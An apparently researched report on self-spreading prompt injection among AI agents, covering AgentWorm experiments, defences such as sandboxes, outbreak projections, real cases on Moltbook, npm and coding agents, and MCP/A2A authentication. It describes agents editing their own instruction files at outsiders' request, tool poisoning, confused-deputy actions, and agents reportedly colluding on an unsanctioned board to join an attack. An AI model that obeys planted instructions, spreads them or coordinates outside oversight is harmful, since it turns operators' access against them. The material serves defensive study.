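An average of 4.8 with a limit of five means most skill chains were still going when the test ended, so their real reach is unknown. An agent using the skill or web route only has to pass on a name or a link, and the next agent gets the original text from the source. This keeps the text intact, but defenders can stop the spread by taking down the page or the skill.

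With direct messages, each agent's model had to write the text out again, which weakened it. An order from a coordinator might become a suggestion from a colleague, and precise steps became vague. If the survival rate stayed at 74% per hop, half of the remaining chains would end about every 2.3 hops, compared with about every 17 hops at 96%.

*Share-Borne AI Virus*, the study of assistants whose users exchange files, found a similar loss. In its main experiments, a service run by the attacker restored the text after each hop. A chain then had a 71% chance of continuing to another hop with GPT-5.6 Luna, 84% with Kimi-K2.6, 93% with GPT-OSS-120B and 98% with DeepSeek-V4-Pro. The researchers also tested the smaller DeepSeek-V4-Flash without the service. The chance of continuing was 73%, and the instruction reached a second assistant in 30% of runs and a fourth in 5%. The assistants lost the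 instruction mainly by leaving it out of the new files they wrote, and less often by rewording it.

The 73% and 74% figures are probably close by coincidence, since the two studies used different models, sent the instruction by different routes and defined infection differently. But both suggest that an instruction copied by models alone tends to fade within a few hops. Attackers can try to prevent this by optimizing the text. Zha and Wang used one language model to write attack text, a second to summarize and rephrase it, and a third to judge whether the result would still work. They report that the optimized text kept more of its effect than ordinary text, but they give no figures, and heavy compression still changed the exact wording.

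A fading chain does not have to mean a dying outbreak, because one infected agent can start several chains.

### What stopped AgentWorm

Zhang and colleagues first tried adding warnings to the agents' own instruction files, using wording that OpenClaw users had published. They tested the warnings on four of the five models, where the attack had previously succeeded 65% of the time. General advice to be careful lowered the success rate to 55%. With advice to treat messages and web pages as data, it was 53%. An explicit rule against changing the instruction files at an outsider's request lowered it to 37%. The rule often failed because it ended up in the same file as the attacker's text. The model treated both as equally authoritative and tended to follow the one with more concrete steps.

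OpenClaw's security settings don't depend on the model's judgment. One of them blocks commands or allows only approved ones. With this setting on, none of the payloads ran, so the overall success rate was zero. But agents still saved the instruction in 75% of trials and passed it on in 70%, almost as often as without the setting, because editing a file doesn't require a command.

Sandbox isolation stopped the attack in every trial, with every model and route. OpenClaw can run an agent's tools inside a container, a closed-off environment that it discards when the session ends. The agent may still agree to edit its instruction file, but the change never reaches the real file and is gone by the next session. Isolation is more dependable than a warning because it works even when the model doesn't recognize the attack. However, the agent also loses any useful changes it makes to its instruction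 files.

The result may not hold for attacks that don't need a saved file. When Zha and Wang turned off file writing in one of their frameworks, their attack no longer persisted but could still spread through messages. When they turned off messages instead, the attack persisted but could not spread. Turning off both prevented persistence and spread, but the agent could then no longer do its normal work. An agent in a sandbox might likewise read an instruction and pass it on within the same session.

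Containers don't always separate agents from each other. Wu, Ying and colleagues (2026), in *Collective Loss of Control in LLM Agent Systems*, started two containers with the default settings of mini-SWE-agent, a public coding agent. They could read a file in one container from the other over a shared network, and only disabling the receiving container's network blocked this. The test involved no models, so it shows that a path existed but not that agents would find it.

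Zha and Wang propose a defence for files that agents have to keep. The agent's software marks any file that outside text may have influenced, and doesn't let the model read that file while the model has permission to do anything risky. They report that this and related measures blocked all their attacks without disrupting ordinary work. They also prove that no worm can persist under these rules if the software catches every such read and never loses track of outside influence. Those conditions are hard to meet when files pass between companies that use different software.

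Few people seem to use OpenClaw's existing protections. In April 2026, Zhang and colleagues collected the OpenClaw configuration files they could find on GitHub. None of the 36 users' backup files or 14 active deployments restricted commands or turned on the sandbox. Yet 29 of the 36 backups required a login to reach the agent, so their owners had thought about security. A login doesn't stop AgentWorm, which arrives through channels the agent already reads. People who publish their settings may not be typical, and even if the 36 backups were a random sample, up to about 10% of all users could plausibly have a sandbox turned on. One user complained that approving commands took 20 to 30 minutes a day and went back to an older version.

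### The arithmetic of an outbreak

Zhang and colleagues used their success rates to project how AgentWorm would spread through 40,000 OpenClaw agents, roughly the number in active use. In each cycle of their model, an infected agent contacts *k* others and infects each with probability *p*, so an early case causes *k* × *p* new cases on average. With five contacts and Minimax-M2.5's success rate of 84%, that average is 5 × 0.84 = 4.2.

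Operators also clean up a share *g* of infected agents in each cycle. One infected agent becomes 1 + *k* × *p* infected agents, and a share 1 − *g* of these remain after the cleanup. The infection grows if

(1 + *k* × *p*) × (1 − *g*) > 1

which is the same as *k* × *p* > *g*/(1 − *g*). Below that limit, it dies out.

If operators clean up half of the infected agents in each cycle, the limit for *k* × *p* is 1. Kimi-K2.5, with a success rate of 40%, then spreads the infection with five contacts (5 × 0.40 = 2.0) but not with two (2 × 0.40 = 0.8). If operators clean up only 5%, the limit drops to about 0.053, or one new case per cycle for every 19 infected agents, because an infected agent has many cycles in which to infect others. The paper is therefore wrong to state that any value of *k* × *p* above 1 guarantees an outbreak, since the limit is higher than 1 when operators clean up more than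 half of the infected agents. When they clean up less than half, the infection can spread even if the value is below 1.

With five contacts and 5% cleanup, the projection ends with 95% to 97% of agents infected, whichever of the five models they use. Agents on Minimax-M2.5 get close to that level in seven or eight cycles. With 50% cleanup, infection settles at 37% to 58% of agents. To stop the spread with five contacts, operators would have to clean up more than 67% of infected agents per cycle on Kimi-K2.5 and more than 81% on Minimax-M2.5.

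### How far to trust the projection

Zhang and colleagues assumed the figure of five contacts and call it conservative, but they didn't measure how many agents a typical OpenClaw agent deals with. The model also assumes every agent is equally likely to meet every other. Real agents mostly deal with the same partners repeatedly, and an infected agent can't infect the same partner twice unless someone cleans that partner up first.

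The success rates also come from trials that favored the attacker. Each trial allowed up to three attempts of up to eight conversational turns. An infected agent with five contacts could therefore take up to 120 turns per cycle trying to persuade them, which someone might notice. The study also reports first-attempt success rates, which give lower values of *k* × *p*.

| Model | Success on first attempt | Success within three attempts | New cases per cycle, first attempt | New cases per cycle, three attempts |
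|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minimax-M2.5 | 62% | 84% | 3.1 | 4.2 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 54% | 78% | 2.7 | 3.9 |
| GLM-5 | 48% | 56% | 2.4 | 2.8 |
| Nemotron-3-Super | 46% | 56% | 2.3 | 2.8 |
| Kimi-K2.5 | 22% | 40% | 1.1 | 2.0 |

With 50% cleanup, Kimi-K2.5's value of 1.1 is barely above the limit, and the same equations leave about 7% of agents infected instead of 37%. With 5% cleanup, the change hardly matters because 1.1 is still far above the limit of 0.053.

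Counting carriers, the agents that pass the instruction on without running the payload, would instead raise the estimate. The projection includes only agents that did both. Kimi-K2.5 passed the instruction on in 55% of trials, which would give 2.75 new cases per cycle instead of 2.0. With the setting that blocks commands, agents on the four tested models passed it on 70% of the time, which would give 3.5 new cases per cycle even though the measured success rate was zero.

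A fixed *p* is also more realistic for some routes than others. It is reasonable for skills, where every agent gets the same text. When models rewrite the text, *p* probably falls with each hop, so the outbreak might stall even after spreading rapidly in the first few cycles.

The form an instruction arrives in may matter as much as the model. Wu and colleagues gave four model set-ups 20 tasks in which they could take a prohibited action, and they did so in at most 5% of normal tasks. When the researchers inserted a half-finished record of another agent's harmful work and told the models to continue, the rate rose to between 40% and 95%, which was 5 to 45 percentage points higher than when they asked for the same harm directly. An agent that refuses a harmful request may therefore still continue harmful work already under way. Messages from another company would usually have less authority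 than such a record, so these rates don't apply to A2A either.

*Share-Borne AI Virus* offers a check on AgentWorm's projection because it counted infections in a simulated network instead of calculating them from a success rate. In networks of 30 assistants, each early case infected 1.3 to 2.1 others over the whole run, not per cycle. The total grew steadily, by about one assistant every two time steps, rather than explosively as in the projection. The instruction still reached 60% to 80% of assistants with GPT-5.6 Luna and at least 90% with GPT-OSS-120B and DeepSeek-V4-Pro. Slow contact delayed the spread more than it limited its reach, although the attacker's service was restoring the text throughout.

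The projection can't be converted into days because a cycle has no fixed length. Zha and Wang's agents woke up on a schedule to look for work, and the instruction spread further each time. If agents wake up frequently, Zha and Wang expect it to reach every connected agent within minutes. If the retailer's agent contacts its suppliers once a week, eight cycles take eight weeks, which gives people much more time to notice.

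In the AgentWorm tests, all the agents ran on one computer and exchanged messages through a simulated channel. They had separate files and settings, but the tests included no boundary between companies, such as a company's filter, approval rule or security team. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that real channels also have ordinary traffic, which could distract an agent from the attacker's message, and people who might intervene. They expect the attack to spread more slowly and succeed less often outside the laboratory.

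### Fewer or filtered links between companies

Suppose each company runs one agent, so every hop crosses a company border. With Minimax-M2.5's success rate and two outside contacts per cycle, each infected agent infects about 1.7 others. If operators clean up half of the infected agents per cycle, the instruction spreads. A filter that stops half of the injected messages reduces new infections per infected agent to 0.84, and the outbreak dies out.

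If operators clean up only 5% per cycle, the same filter is too weak, because it would have to stop about 97% of injected messages to bring the number below 0.053. Filters and fewer links therefore work much better when operators also find infected agents quickly, which is difficult when they are carriers that do no visible damage.

Agents that can't adopt the instruction lower the reproduction number, as vaccinated people do in an epidemic. For agents running Minimax-M2.5, with five contacts and 50% cleanup, about 76% would need effective sandboxes to stop AgentWorm. Under the projection's conditions, those agents would also help protect the partners that lack effective sandboxes.

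Even when agents average two contacts each, a carrier's agent can deal with hundreds of customers. In the larger networks of *Share-Borne AI Virus*, 53% of infected assistants infected nobody, while the most active fifth caused 69% of the infections. Each of the three biggest spreaders was the assistant whose files the most others read. Filtering the carrier's outgoing messages might do more good than using the same filter at dozens of small retailers. The researchers likewise suggest screening widely shared files first.

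The number of messages may matter more than the number of partners. *Reliability-Contagion Feasibility in LLM Multi-Agent Networks* (2026), a mostly theoretical paper on false claims passing between agents, finds that in its simplest model, extra links don't make an outbreak easier if each agent sends a fixed number of messages. A retailer that splits the same orders among ten suppliers instead of two may therefore add little risk. Cutting links also leaves an agent with fewer ways to check what any one source tells it.

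Companies won't all clean their agents at the same rate. If the supplier cleans its agent within a day but the carrier takes a month, the supplier's agent can pick up the instruction again from the carrier's. The projection therefore treats every cleaned agent as immediately vulnerable again, which is too pessimistic if the supplier also turns on a sandbox or blocks the carrier's messages. The supplier can't clean the carrier's agent, but it can do both of these things without the carrier's help.

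## Has it happened outside the laboratory?

Attackers have already planted instructions for agents on a social network, in software packages and on a user's computer, and at least one agent tried to carry them out. But none of the cases below, which run from January to October 2026, is a confirmed example of an instruction spreading between different organizations' agents. Four questions separate that kind of contagion from other attacks:

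1. Did someone inject text for an agent to follow?
2. Did a second agent act on it? The first agent is the one the attacker reached directly, and the attacker's own agents don't count.
3. Did the second agent pass the instruction on?
4. Did the instruction cross from one organization's agent to another's?

Security researchers staged some of these attacks themselves, but on systems that real people and companies were using.

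### Injected posts on Moltbook

Moltbook is a social network for AI agents that opened in late January 2026. The agents, many of which run on OpenClaw, post, comment and vote much as people do on Reddit. Moltbook's set-up instructions encourage each agent to check in every 30 minutes, according to Zenity Labs' *Turning Moltbook Into a Global Botnet Map*. The agent then fetches new posts and may act on them without asking its owner.

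Riegler and Gautam's *Risk Assessment Report* (2026) found instructions aimed at agents in 506 of 19,802 posts from 28–31 January, or 2.6%. One account wrote about 60 of these posts, nearly all identical, asking readers to upvote the post and follow a particular account. Riegler and Gautam warn about what an agent could do after reading such a post, but don't report that any agent did it.

The 2.6% figure depends heavily on what counts as an injection. *When Agents Talk* (10a Labs, 2026) classed 1.48% of 228,684 posts as malicious, a category that also includes scams and attempts to steal passwords. *Agents in the Wild* (Zhang, Mei and colleagues, 2026) searched about 483,000 posts and comments for typical attack wording and found 15,915 attacks, but labelled only 3.7% of them (about 590) as prompt injection. Most of the rest were commands for Moltbook's own programming interface, and Riegler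 and Gautam's count of injections probably includes some of these commands.

Zhang, Mei and colleagues also looked at how agents replied to attack posts. They judged 4.9% of the replies compliant, while 7.5% warned others or reported the post. A compliant reply doesn't show that the agent did anything beyond replying. Many of the attack posts urged agents to free themselves from human control, so a reply could count as compliant just by agreeing.

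Some posts had a more obvious criminal purpose. Zenity Labs' *Agent-to-Agent Exploitation in the Wild* describes an account that used an emotional story to draw agents to its other posts, which told them to create a skill that would transfer cryptocurrency without asking for confirmation. Some agents recognized the attack and warned others in the comments. Zenity Labs had not verified that the attack ever succeeded.

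It is also hard to tell which accounts are independent agents. People can post through agent accounts, and *The Moltbook Illusion* (Li, 2026) concluded from the timing of posts that humans were behind most of the stories that made Moltbook famous. Zhang, Mei and colleagues found signs of shared control in 13.7% of agents. In the largest case, the same message appeared 2,411 times under 136 names. A text repeated across Moltbook may therefore come from one person with many accounts rather than from agents persuading each other.

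### An experiment on Moltbook's live agents

Zenity Labs also tested whether its own posts could make strangers' agents act. The researchers first showed draft posts to test agents running on GPT-5.2 and Claude models. The agents mostly ignored simple injections but responded well to stories about how agents are configured, especially ones that ended with an open question. The researchers then published many variations on Moltbook from several accounts, with a link to a harmless page that recorded each visit, and upvoted some of the posts themselves.

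In less than a week, the page received more than 1,600 visits from over 1,000 internet addresses in more than 70 countries. Zenity Labs equates addresses with agents, but refers to "hundreds" of active agents in its conclusion. One agent can use several addresses, and people can follow links too. Opening a link is also weaker evidence that an agent obeyed an instruction than moving money would be, because agents often open links during ordinary browsing.

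Other agents then began publishing variations of the posts. Zenity says this extended the campaign's reach without further effort by the attacker, which is the closest any of these cases comes to self-replication. But the visits don't show whether the copies led any further agents to act. If a copy kept the link, its visitors would have been mixed in with those from the original posts. The agents' owners may also have told them to publish the variations.

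### A worm that carried injected instructions

In February 2026, the security company Socket disclosed a worm called SANDWORM_MODE in packages on npm. CrowdStrike's *Denying the Worm* (2026) reports 19 malicious packages published under two names. According to CyberInsider, the worm added a rogue MCP server to the settings of coding assistants, including Claude Desktop, Cursor and Windsurf. The server's tools had harmless-sounding names but contained hidden instructions to collect login keys and passwords without telling the user, a technique known as tool poisoning.

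However, the worm's own code could spread it without agents. It used npm and GitHub credentials that it had stolen, as Kodem's *SANDWORM_MODE* (2026) explains. The injected instructions were one more way to steal credentials. An assistant that handed over a publishing password could have helped the worm reach more victims, but it is not known whether any did.

It is also unclear how far the worm spread as ordinary software. Kodem calls the 19 packages "compromised" but also describes them as typosquats, packages whose names resemble those of popular ones. Attackers normally create typosquats themselves, so the count doesn't show that the worm took over anyone else's packages.

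### False error reports and a hijacked bot

Sentry collects error reports from apps. Each app sends its reports with a public key that anyone can find in a website's code. Tenet Security's *A Fake Bug Report Hijacks Your AI Coding Agent* shows how an attacker can use that key to submit a false error containing instructions. When a developer asks a coding agent to fix the error, the agent fetches it through Sentry's MCP server and runs the attacker's code with the developer's privileges. The injected commands look just like Sentry's advice on fixing errors, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *New “Agentjacking” Attacks Could Hijack AI Coding Agents*.

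Tenet Security found 2,388 organizations exposed to this attack, though that doesn't mean anyone had attacked them. In its controlled tests, more than 100 agents acted on false errors. Tenet confirmed that agents ran its code at real organizations, from a Fortune 500 company to independent developers. Each agent in the tests read a false error directly, so the tests did not show the attack spreading from one agent to another.

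In another case, someone reportedly used a GitHub issue title to make an issue-sorting agent expose an access token. This eventually led to a compromised npm package, according to Tech Newsday's *Researchers warn AI coding agents can be manipulated through hidden skill files*. Anyone who installed the package would have received malicious software, but not necessarily the instruction in the issue title.

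### The file in the Downloads folder

In October 2026, Forever Security described an attack on one of its customers. A coding agent had tried to install a malicious npm package called function-color, and Forever's software blocked it. The agent was following instructions in a file named AGENTS.md in the customer's Downloads folder, according to Help Net Security's *AI coding agents fall for malicious instructions planted in the Downloads folder* (2026). Developers use files with this name to give coding agents instructions for a project. A website can save one to the Downloads folder without a click or the user's permission, but nobody knows how this one got there.

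The file looked like ordinary engineering guidelines and was aimed at OpenAI's Codex. When Forever's researchers opened Codex in a folder containing the file and gave it any task, Codex ran the attacker's code in more than 90% of attempts. *CodexとClaude Codeに攻撃の恐れ、悪意ある指示ファイルで不正コード実行* (Mynavi News, 2026) reports that Codex added a server called "project tools", apparently an MCP server, to its own settings before starting the user's task. The settings apply to the whole computer, so later sessions in other projects also ran the attacker's command.

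The researchers wrote a similar file for Anthropic's Claude Code, with instructions to route its requests through the attacker's server. Claude Code did so about half the time, exposing the user's login token. The file also contained instructions to start a helper agent. In about a fifth of tests, this let the researchers run code in the same session. A second agent did act in this case, but it was on the same computer and received its instructions from the attacker's server.

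### Outdated instructions that agents still followed

An agent can cause similar harm by following text that nobody injected. Many companies publish a file called llms.txt on their websites to tell agents how to use their products. Researchers at Pandex found files that referred to nonexistent software packages, so they registered some of the names and uploaded harmless code that reported back when it ran. A Fortune 500 company's system ran the code within an hour, followed by a few dozen others, according to TechRadar's *Top AI tools including Claude, Codex, and Hermes installed suspicious code*.

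This case fails the first test because the instructions were mistakes, but it shows that agents inside large companies will act on text from other companies. Someone has exploited the same weakness by registering a package name listed in clerk.com's file and using it to distribute real malware, although Mondo's *Popularni AI agenti uhvaćeni u opasnom propustu* says it is not known whether this infected anyone.

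### The four tests applied

| Case | Injected text? | Second agent acted on it? | That agent passed it on? | Crossed between organizations' agents? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Injected posts on Moltbook | Yes: 506 posts in the first sample | Not known: the studies saw posts and replies, not actions on owners' computers | Not known: many copies came from accounts under shared control | Not known |
| Zenity Labs' Moltbook campaign | Yes: researchers' posts with a harmless link | Not known: over 1,000 addresses visited the link, but the effect of the copies was not measured | Not known: some agents published variations, but perhaps only first readers | Not known: the copies were public, but no one traced an action to them |
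| SANDWORM_MODE | Yes: hidden instructions in a rogue MCP server's tools | Not known: no evidence that even a first agent obeyed | Not known: the worm's own code did the copying | Not known for the instruction: the code was built to spread through stolen accounts |
| False Sentry errors | Yes: researchers' false reports | None reported: each agent read a false error directly | None reported | None reported: the researchers reached each organization separately |
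| GitHub issue title | Yes, reportedly | None reported: one agent exposed a token | None reported | None reported for the instruction: the attack produced a compromised package |
| File in the Downloads folder | Yes: a planted AGENTS.md | None reported: one agent tried to install the package | None reported: Forever's software blocked the installation | Not known: the file's origin is a mystery |

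No confirmed case here meets the second test, so none meets all four. The table omits Mohiuddin's disclosures because they concern exploitable flaws rather than attacks.

The July 2026 attack on Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models, involved agents influencing each other on a much larger scale. METR, an organization that evaluates AI models, reported in August that about 1,200 supposedly isolated OpenAI agents had exchanged messages on an unsanctioned board during a cybersecurity evaluation, and that about 700 joined the attack. But nobody has reported that an outsider's injection started it.

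### Why a lack of reports proves little

A company that investigates an unwanted action by its agent may find nothing that looks like an attack. In the Sentry tests, Tenet Security found that every step was authorized. Firewalls and attack-monitoring software missed the problem, according to The Next Web's *Agentjacking*. Because logs often leave out the text that prompted an action, an engineer may blame the action on a model's mistake or a developer's carelessness.

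Forever found the planted file only because its software recognized a malicious package and the researchers then asked who had ordered the installation. Even with access to the customer's computer, they couldn't trace the file to its source.

Anyone can read the posts on Moltbook, but agents usually act on them on their owners' computers, where outsiders can't see what they do. Zenity Labs could measure a response only because it had planted a link to its own server, which recorded the visits. Someone studying another attacker's posts doesn't have those records.

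To confirm that an instruction spread through several companies, investigators need evidence from each one. Suppose an instruction passes through the supplier's, the carrier's and another customer's agents, and each company has a 50% chance of having kept the text its agent read. Investigators could recover all three texts in only one case out of eight, even if every company shared its records.

The lack of reports is better evidence against a large, destructive outbreak than against a small or quiet one. If most OpenClaw agents started running harmful commands, as in AgentWorm's projection, many owners would probably notice. They would be much less likely to notice a single misdirected truck or an agent that only passed the instruction on.

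Researchers might have spotted a self-copying post on Moltbook if one had spread, because the same text would have appeared under many unrelated names. But Moltbook can suspend accounts for posting near-identical text, as Zenity Labs found when it reused a post. A worm that copied itself exactly would so have trouble spreading there, and one that changed its wording would be harder to recognize.

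### Attackers have easier methods

There may also be few cases to find. The makers of SANDWORM_MODE knew how to inject instructions into coding assistants, but they used stolen credentials to spread their worm. A stolen publishing password works until someone revokes it or another check blocks it, whereas an injected instruction keeps spreading only if each new model it reaches follows it. The attacker usually can't see which model comes next or why an attempt failed.

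Other attacks work without a model. Google Cloud describes a project file, linked to an attacker that Google tracks, that can make a code editor download and run malicious code when a developer opens the folder. Some ClawHub skills tricked users into running a harmful command themselves, and Fortune (2026) reported that one of them reached the store's front page. An attacker can also send the same false error to hundreds of companies.

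This is probably much of the reason no contagion has been confirmed, although we don't know how many cases went unnoticed. Attackers have some reason to use injected text, since operating systems ask for approval before running a downloaded program but not before an agent reads a text file. Whoever wrote the file in the Downloads folder took advantage of this, but only to get one agent to install ordinary malware. An attacker who can do that has little need for an instruction that survives being passed through several agents.

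## What does authentication stop, and what does it let through?

Authentication lets one program check who is at the other end of a connection. It can stop someone from posing as the supplier, or a thief from using a stolen login at a second company. But an attacker's instruction can still arrive through the supplier's real agent, because authentication only confirms that the request comes from that agent. MCP and A2A check identity in different ways, and many MCP servers don't check it at all.

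### How an MCP server checks its caller

For servers on the internet, MCP uses OAuth, a standard that lets a person give a program limited access to an account without giving it the password. The program gets a token, a string of characters that it presents with each request. Suppose the supplier's quoting agent connects to a remote email server for the first time. Model Context Protocol's *Authorization* (2026) sets out these steps:

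1. The agent's client contacts the email server without a token. The server refuses the request and points to a document that names its authorization server, the system that issues tokens.
2. The client identifies itself to the authorization server, for example by giving the address of a web document that describes it.
3. The client opens a browser, where one of the supplier's employees approves the access. The client's request names the email server as the place where it will use the token.
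4. The browser returns a code to the client. The client trades the code for a token, and must also supply a secret that it created earlier, so a thief who has only the code can't use it.
5. The client sends the token with every request, and the email server checks that the token is valid and meant for that server.

The check in step 5 limits what a hostile server can do with a token. If the quoting agent also uses a currency converter, the converter's operator can't use the token it receives to read the supplier's email, because the email server has to reject tokens meant for other servers. A server also must not pass on a client's token. If the email server needs a file from a storage service, it has to use a separate token from that service's authorization server, according to Model Context Protocol's *Authorization Security Considerations* (2026).

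Even under these rules, a thief can use a stolen token on the server it was meant for until it expires. The standard recommends short token lifetimes but doesn't require them. Tying a token to one server works only if the authorization server supports it.

An attacker who runs an authorization server may try to trick a client into sending it an authorization code issued by a legitimate server. Tigera's *MCP's Auth Hardening* explains that this mix-up attack suits MCP because one client may be registered with a dozen authorization servers. The July 2026 revision therefore requires clients to check the issuer's name, when the response includes it, against the one they expected. Authorization servers don't yet have to include the name, and if a server hasn't advertised that it does, the client accepts a response without it.

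### How an A2A agent proves who it is

An agent card lists the security schemes the agent accepts, which are the ways a caller can prove its identity. One is mutual TLS, in which both sides of an encrypted connection present certificates. A2A Protocol lists support for mutual TLS among the additions in version 1.0, along with a standard way to verify card signatures.

To sign its card, the supplier puts the contents into a fixed layout so that the same card always produces the same bytes. It then signs those bytes with a private key, and the retailer checks the signature with the matching public key. If someone changed the card after it was signed, the check fails.

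Without a signature, a forger could send the retailer's requests to another address, remove a login requirement or advertise skills that the agent doesn't have, according to *Card Signing*, part of the documentation for AG2, a framework for building agents. An encrypted connection protects a card only while it is being sent, but the signature stays with the card when a registry stores it or a client keeps a copy.

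*A2A Protocol 1.0 at the Gateway* notes that signatures are optional. To verify one, the retailer needs a public key that it already trusts. It can get this key from a supplier when they sign a contract. Getting a trusted key is harder for a stranger's agent found in a registry, because an attacker who can replace the agent's card may also be able to replace a key stored beside it. A valid signature also doesn't make the card's claims true, and the agent's owner could sign the kind of repetitive description that models preferred in Qiao and colleagues' tests.

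### Identifying software from another company

MCP has to work between companies that have never dealt with each other, so clients can't always register with a server's owner in advance. The older solution, dynamic client registration, lets a client register itself automatically. The July 2026 revision deprecates it in favor of Client ID Metadata Documents, an IETF proposal in which a client's identifier is a web address where the authorization server reads the client's details. An attacker would normally need control of that address to pose as the client.

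The proposal is still a draft, as is OAuth 2.1, the version of OAuth that MCP uses. The proposal also has a weakness when the client runs on the user's own computer. The browser returns the code to a local address, which another program on the machine could claim. Model Context Protocol states that the documents can't prevent this by themselves, so authorization servers should show a warning when a client uses only local addresses.

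A client's identifier also names a piece of software, not the company using it. If the supplier and the carrier use the same host application, their clients may have the same identifier, and the server has to tell them apart by the account that approved the access. *A First Measurement Study on Authentication Security in Real-World Remote MCP Servers* (Zhou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports that the OpenID Foundation, which develops login standards, has pointed to a lack of standard mechanisms for agents that act across several services. Researchers have proposed credentials specifically for agents, including tokens that record who delegated what to whom.

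### The real agent with the attacker's request

Suppose the supplier and the carrier use all the protections above, and the planted product sheet still leads the quoting agent to book a truck to the wrong address. The carrier's software checks that the request comes from the supplier, that its token is valid and meant for the carrier, and that the supplier is allowed to book trucks. The request correctly passes all these checks, but none of them shows the carrier why the quoting agent chose that address.

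The quoting agent is a confused deputy, using the supplier's account on the attacker's behalf. Stronger authentication doesn't help, since the agent would pass a stronger check too. The certificates that Maloyan and Namiot's AttestMCP would add for MCP servers have the same limit.

MCP's security rules also use the term "confused deputy", but for a narrower problem. Some MCP servers give many clients access to another company's service under a single fixed identity. An attacker who registers a new client with such a server may be able to get a token without the user's consent, so the server must ask the user to approve each newly registered client. This can work because the attacker's client is a separate program that the server can recognize as new, whereas in the supply chain the only new thing is a sentence in a product sheet.

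In *Model Context Protocol (MCP)*, guidance released in May 2026, the US National Security Agency warns that agents may assume another agent's output is valid, and that tasks can pass between agents without a check on their origin, scope or intent. An agent may then treat text in that output as a command.

The NSA recommends signing MCP messages and giving them an expiry time. This would stop someone from altering a booking on its way to the carrier or resending an old one. It wouldn't correct the address, because the quoting agent would sign the message with the wrong address already in it. The guidance also advises treating every output as untrusted, even if it comes from a component the company has vetted. That advice applies to the relay, but the filters it suggests look for injected instructions, and the booking contains only an ordinary address.

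Identity checks could even help the attacker if the carrier drops other checks because of them. For example, a carrier that confirms new delivery addresses by phone might stop doing so for customers whose agents it can verify.

They are more useful after the damage is done, because a carrier that discovers the misdirected truck can tell which customer's agent sent the booking and block that agent while the supplier investigates. The NSA also recommends logging the identities and exact inputs involved in each tool call, which would help the two companies trace the booking if they shared their logs.

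### What changed on 28 July 2026

Under earlier versions of MCP, a client and server began with a handshake, and the server could then give the client a session ID to include in later requests. An attacker who obtained the ID might be able to pose as the user. The July 2026 revision removed both the handshake and the sessions. Each request now carries the protocol version and the client's details, so any copy of a server can answer it, which makes large services easier to run.

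The revision also refined authorization in six ways, including the issuer check. Tabata (2026) points out in *Authorization in MCP 2026-07-28* that these changes mainly clarify how to apply established OAuth practice and that none introduces a fundamentally new concept. Authorization is still optional in the final text, so only servers that use it are forced to make the move to strict OAuth 2.1 requirements that Zavodchik and colleagues expected before the release.

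Without sessions, a server needs another way to recognize unfinished work. It can give the client a handle, an identifier that the client sends back to continue the work. For example, the quoting agent might ask a freight server to prepare a shipment, receive a handle, and send the handle back an hour later to confirm the shipment.

### Can a planted handle work as a credential?

Kale (2026) argues in *MCP's new spec turns a planted prompt into a stolen credential* that a handle an attacker plants or reads through prompt injection is a valid credential. Part of the danger is new, because the old session number traveled in a part of the message that the model didn't need to see. If a tool takes a handle as an input, the model has to read the handle and write it out, so an injected instruction could make the model reveal or replace it.

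Whether the handle is enough by itself depends on the server. A well-designed server records which account created each handle and compares that account with the one behind the token in every request. The table shows the difference this makes for the freight server.

| What the attacker does | If the server accepts any valid handle | If the server also checks the caller's account |
|---|---|---|
| Steals the supplier's handle and uses it from another account | Can work | Fails |
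| Guesses another customer's handle | Can work if handles are predictable | Fails |
| Plants a handle from the attacker's own account for the supplier's agent to use | Can work | Fails |
| Tells the supplier's agent to misuse the supplier's own handle | Can work | Can still work |

Kale's comparison with a credential therefore holds for a server that accepts a handle without checking the caller. He recommends validating the handle on every request, which a server with no authentication can't do because it can't identify the caller. This check doesn't stop the confused deputy in the last row, where the request comes from the right account with the right handle but follows the attacker's instruction. It also can't distinguish between two of the supplier's agents if they share an account.

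Zavodchik and colleagues raise a related problem with state objects, which identify the unfinished work and contain information about it. A client could alter one to reach another customer's work. The specification tells developers to verify that nobody has changed these objects but doesn't prescribe a method. If the server digitally signed each object, it could detect changes but not the theft of an unchanged object, so it would still need to check the caller.

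Developers may well leave out that check. Zhou and colleagues cite an earlier study that found MCP servers commonly reuse a stored authorization for later calls, regardless of who makes them.

### Does MCP have binding security requirements?

Mohiuddin's Internet-Draft, listed under the name Syed, states that the MCP specification "does not define normative security requirements". A normative requirement is one that software must meet to comply with a standard, and standards usually mark it with a capitalized "MUST".

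Mohiuddin's statement is wrong as written. The July 2026 text has a whole page of such requirements. Servers must reject tokens meant for other servers and must not pass on a client's token. Clients must use the secret that protects the code in step 4, and must refuse to continue if the authorization server doesn't support it. These rules predate Mohiuddin's June 2026 draft. Zhou and colleagues trace the protected code to the March 2025 revision and the check on a token's intended server to the June 2025 revision.

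MCP doesn't require a server to authenticate anyone. Authorization is optional, and servers that support it over the internet "SHOULD" follow the standard's rules but aren't required to. A server that runs commands for any stranger can therefore comply with MCP's authorization rules. The NSA quotes MCP's documentation as saying that the protocol can't enforce its own security principles. The NSA's guidance is about the November 2025 revision, but the July revision didn't make authorization mandatory either.

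The draft also shows how quickly security advice for MCP can go out of date. It requires servers to refuse tool calls until the opening handshake is complete, but the MCP revision published a month later removed that handshake.

### How many servers authenticate their callers?

Censys' *MCP Servers on the Internet* reports 12,520 MCP services that anyone on the internet could reach on 28 April 2026. By 6 May the count had passed 21,000. Censys, which scans the internet, had started collecting this data only on 24 April, so much of the increase may come from finding servers that already existed. About 90 of the services advertised tools with names such as "run_command". Censys read the tools' descriptions without calling any of them, so it doesn't know how many of these services would have run a stranger's commands.

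Other studies have looked at authentication more directly. *State of MCP Server Security 2025* (Skverer, 2025), from the security company Astrix, examined the code of more than 5,200 open-source servers. Zhou and colleagues contacted live servers in a study published in May 2026. *Exposed by Design* (Padilla, 2026) tested a smaller set of live servers that July.

| Study | What it examined | OAuth | Long-lived keys or tokens | No authentication |
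|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skverer | Over 5,200 open-source servers | 8.5% | 53% | 12% needed no credentials |
| Zhou and colleagues | 7,973 live servers | 30% | 29% | 41% |
| Padilla | 414 live servers | 8% | Not separated | Not separated |

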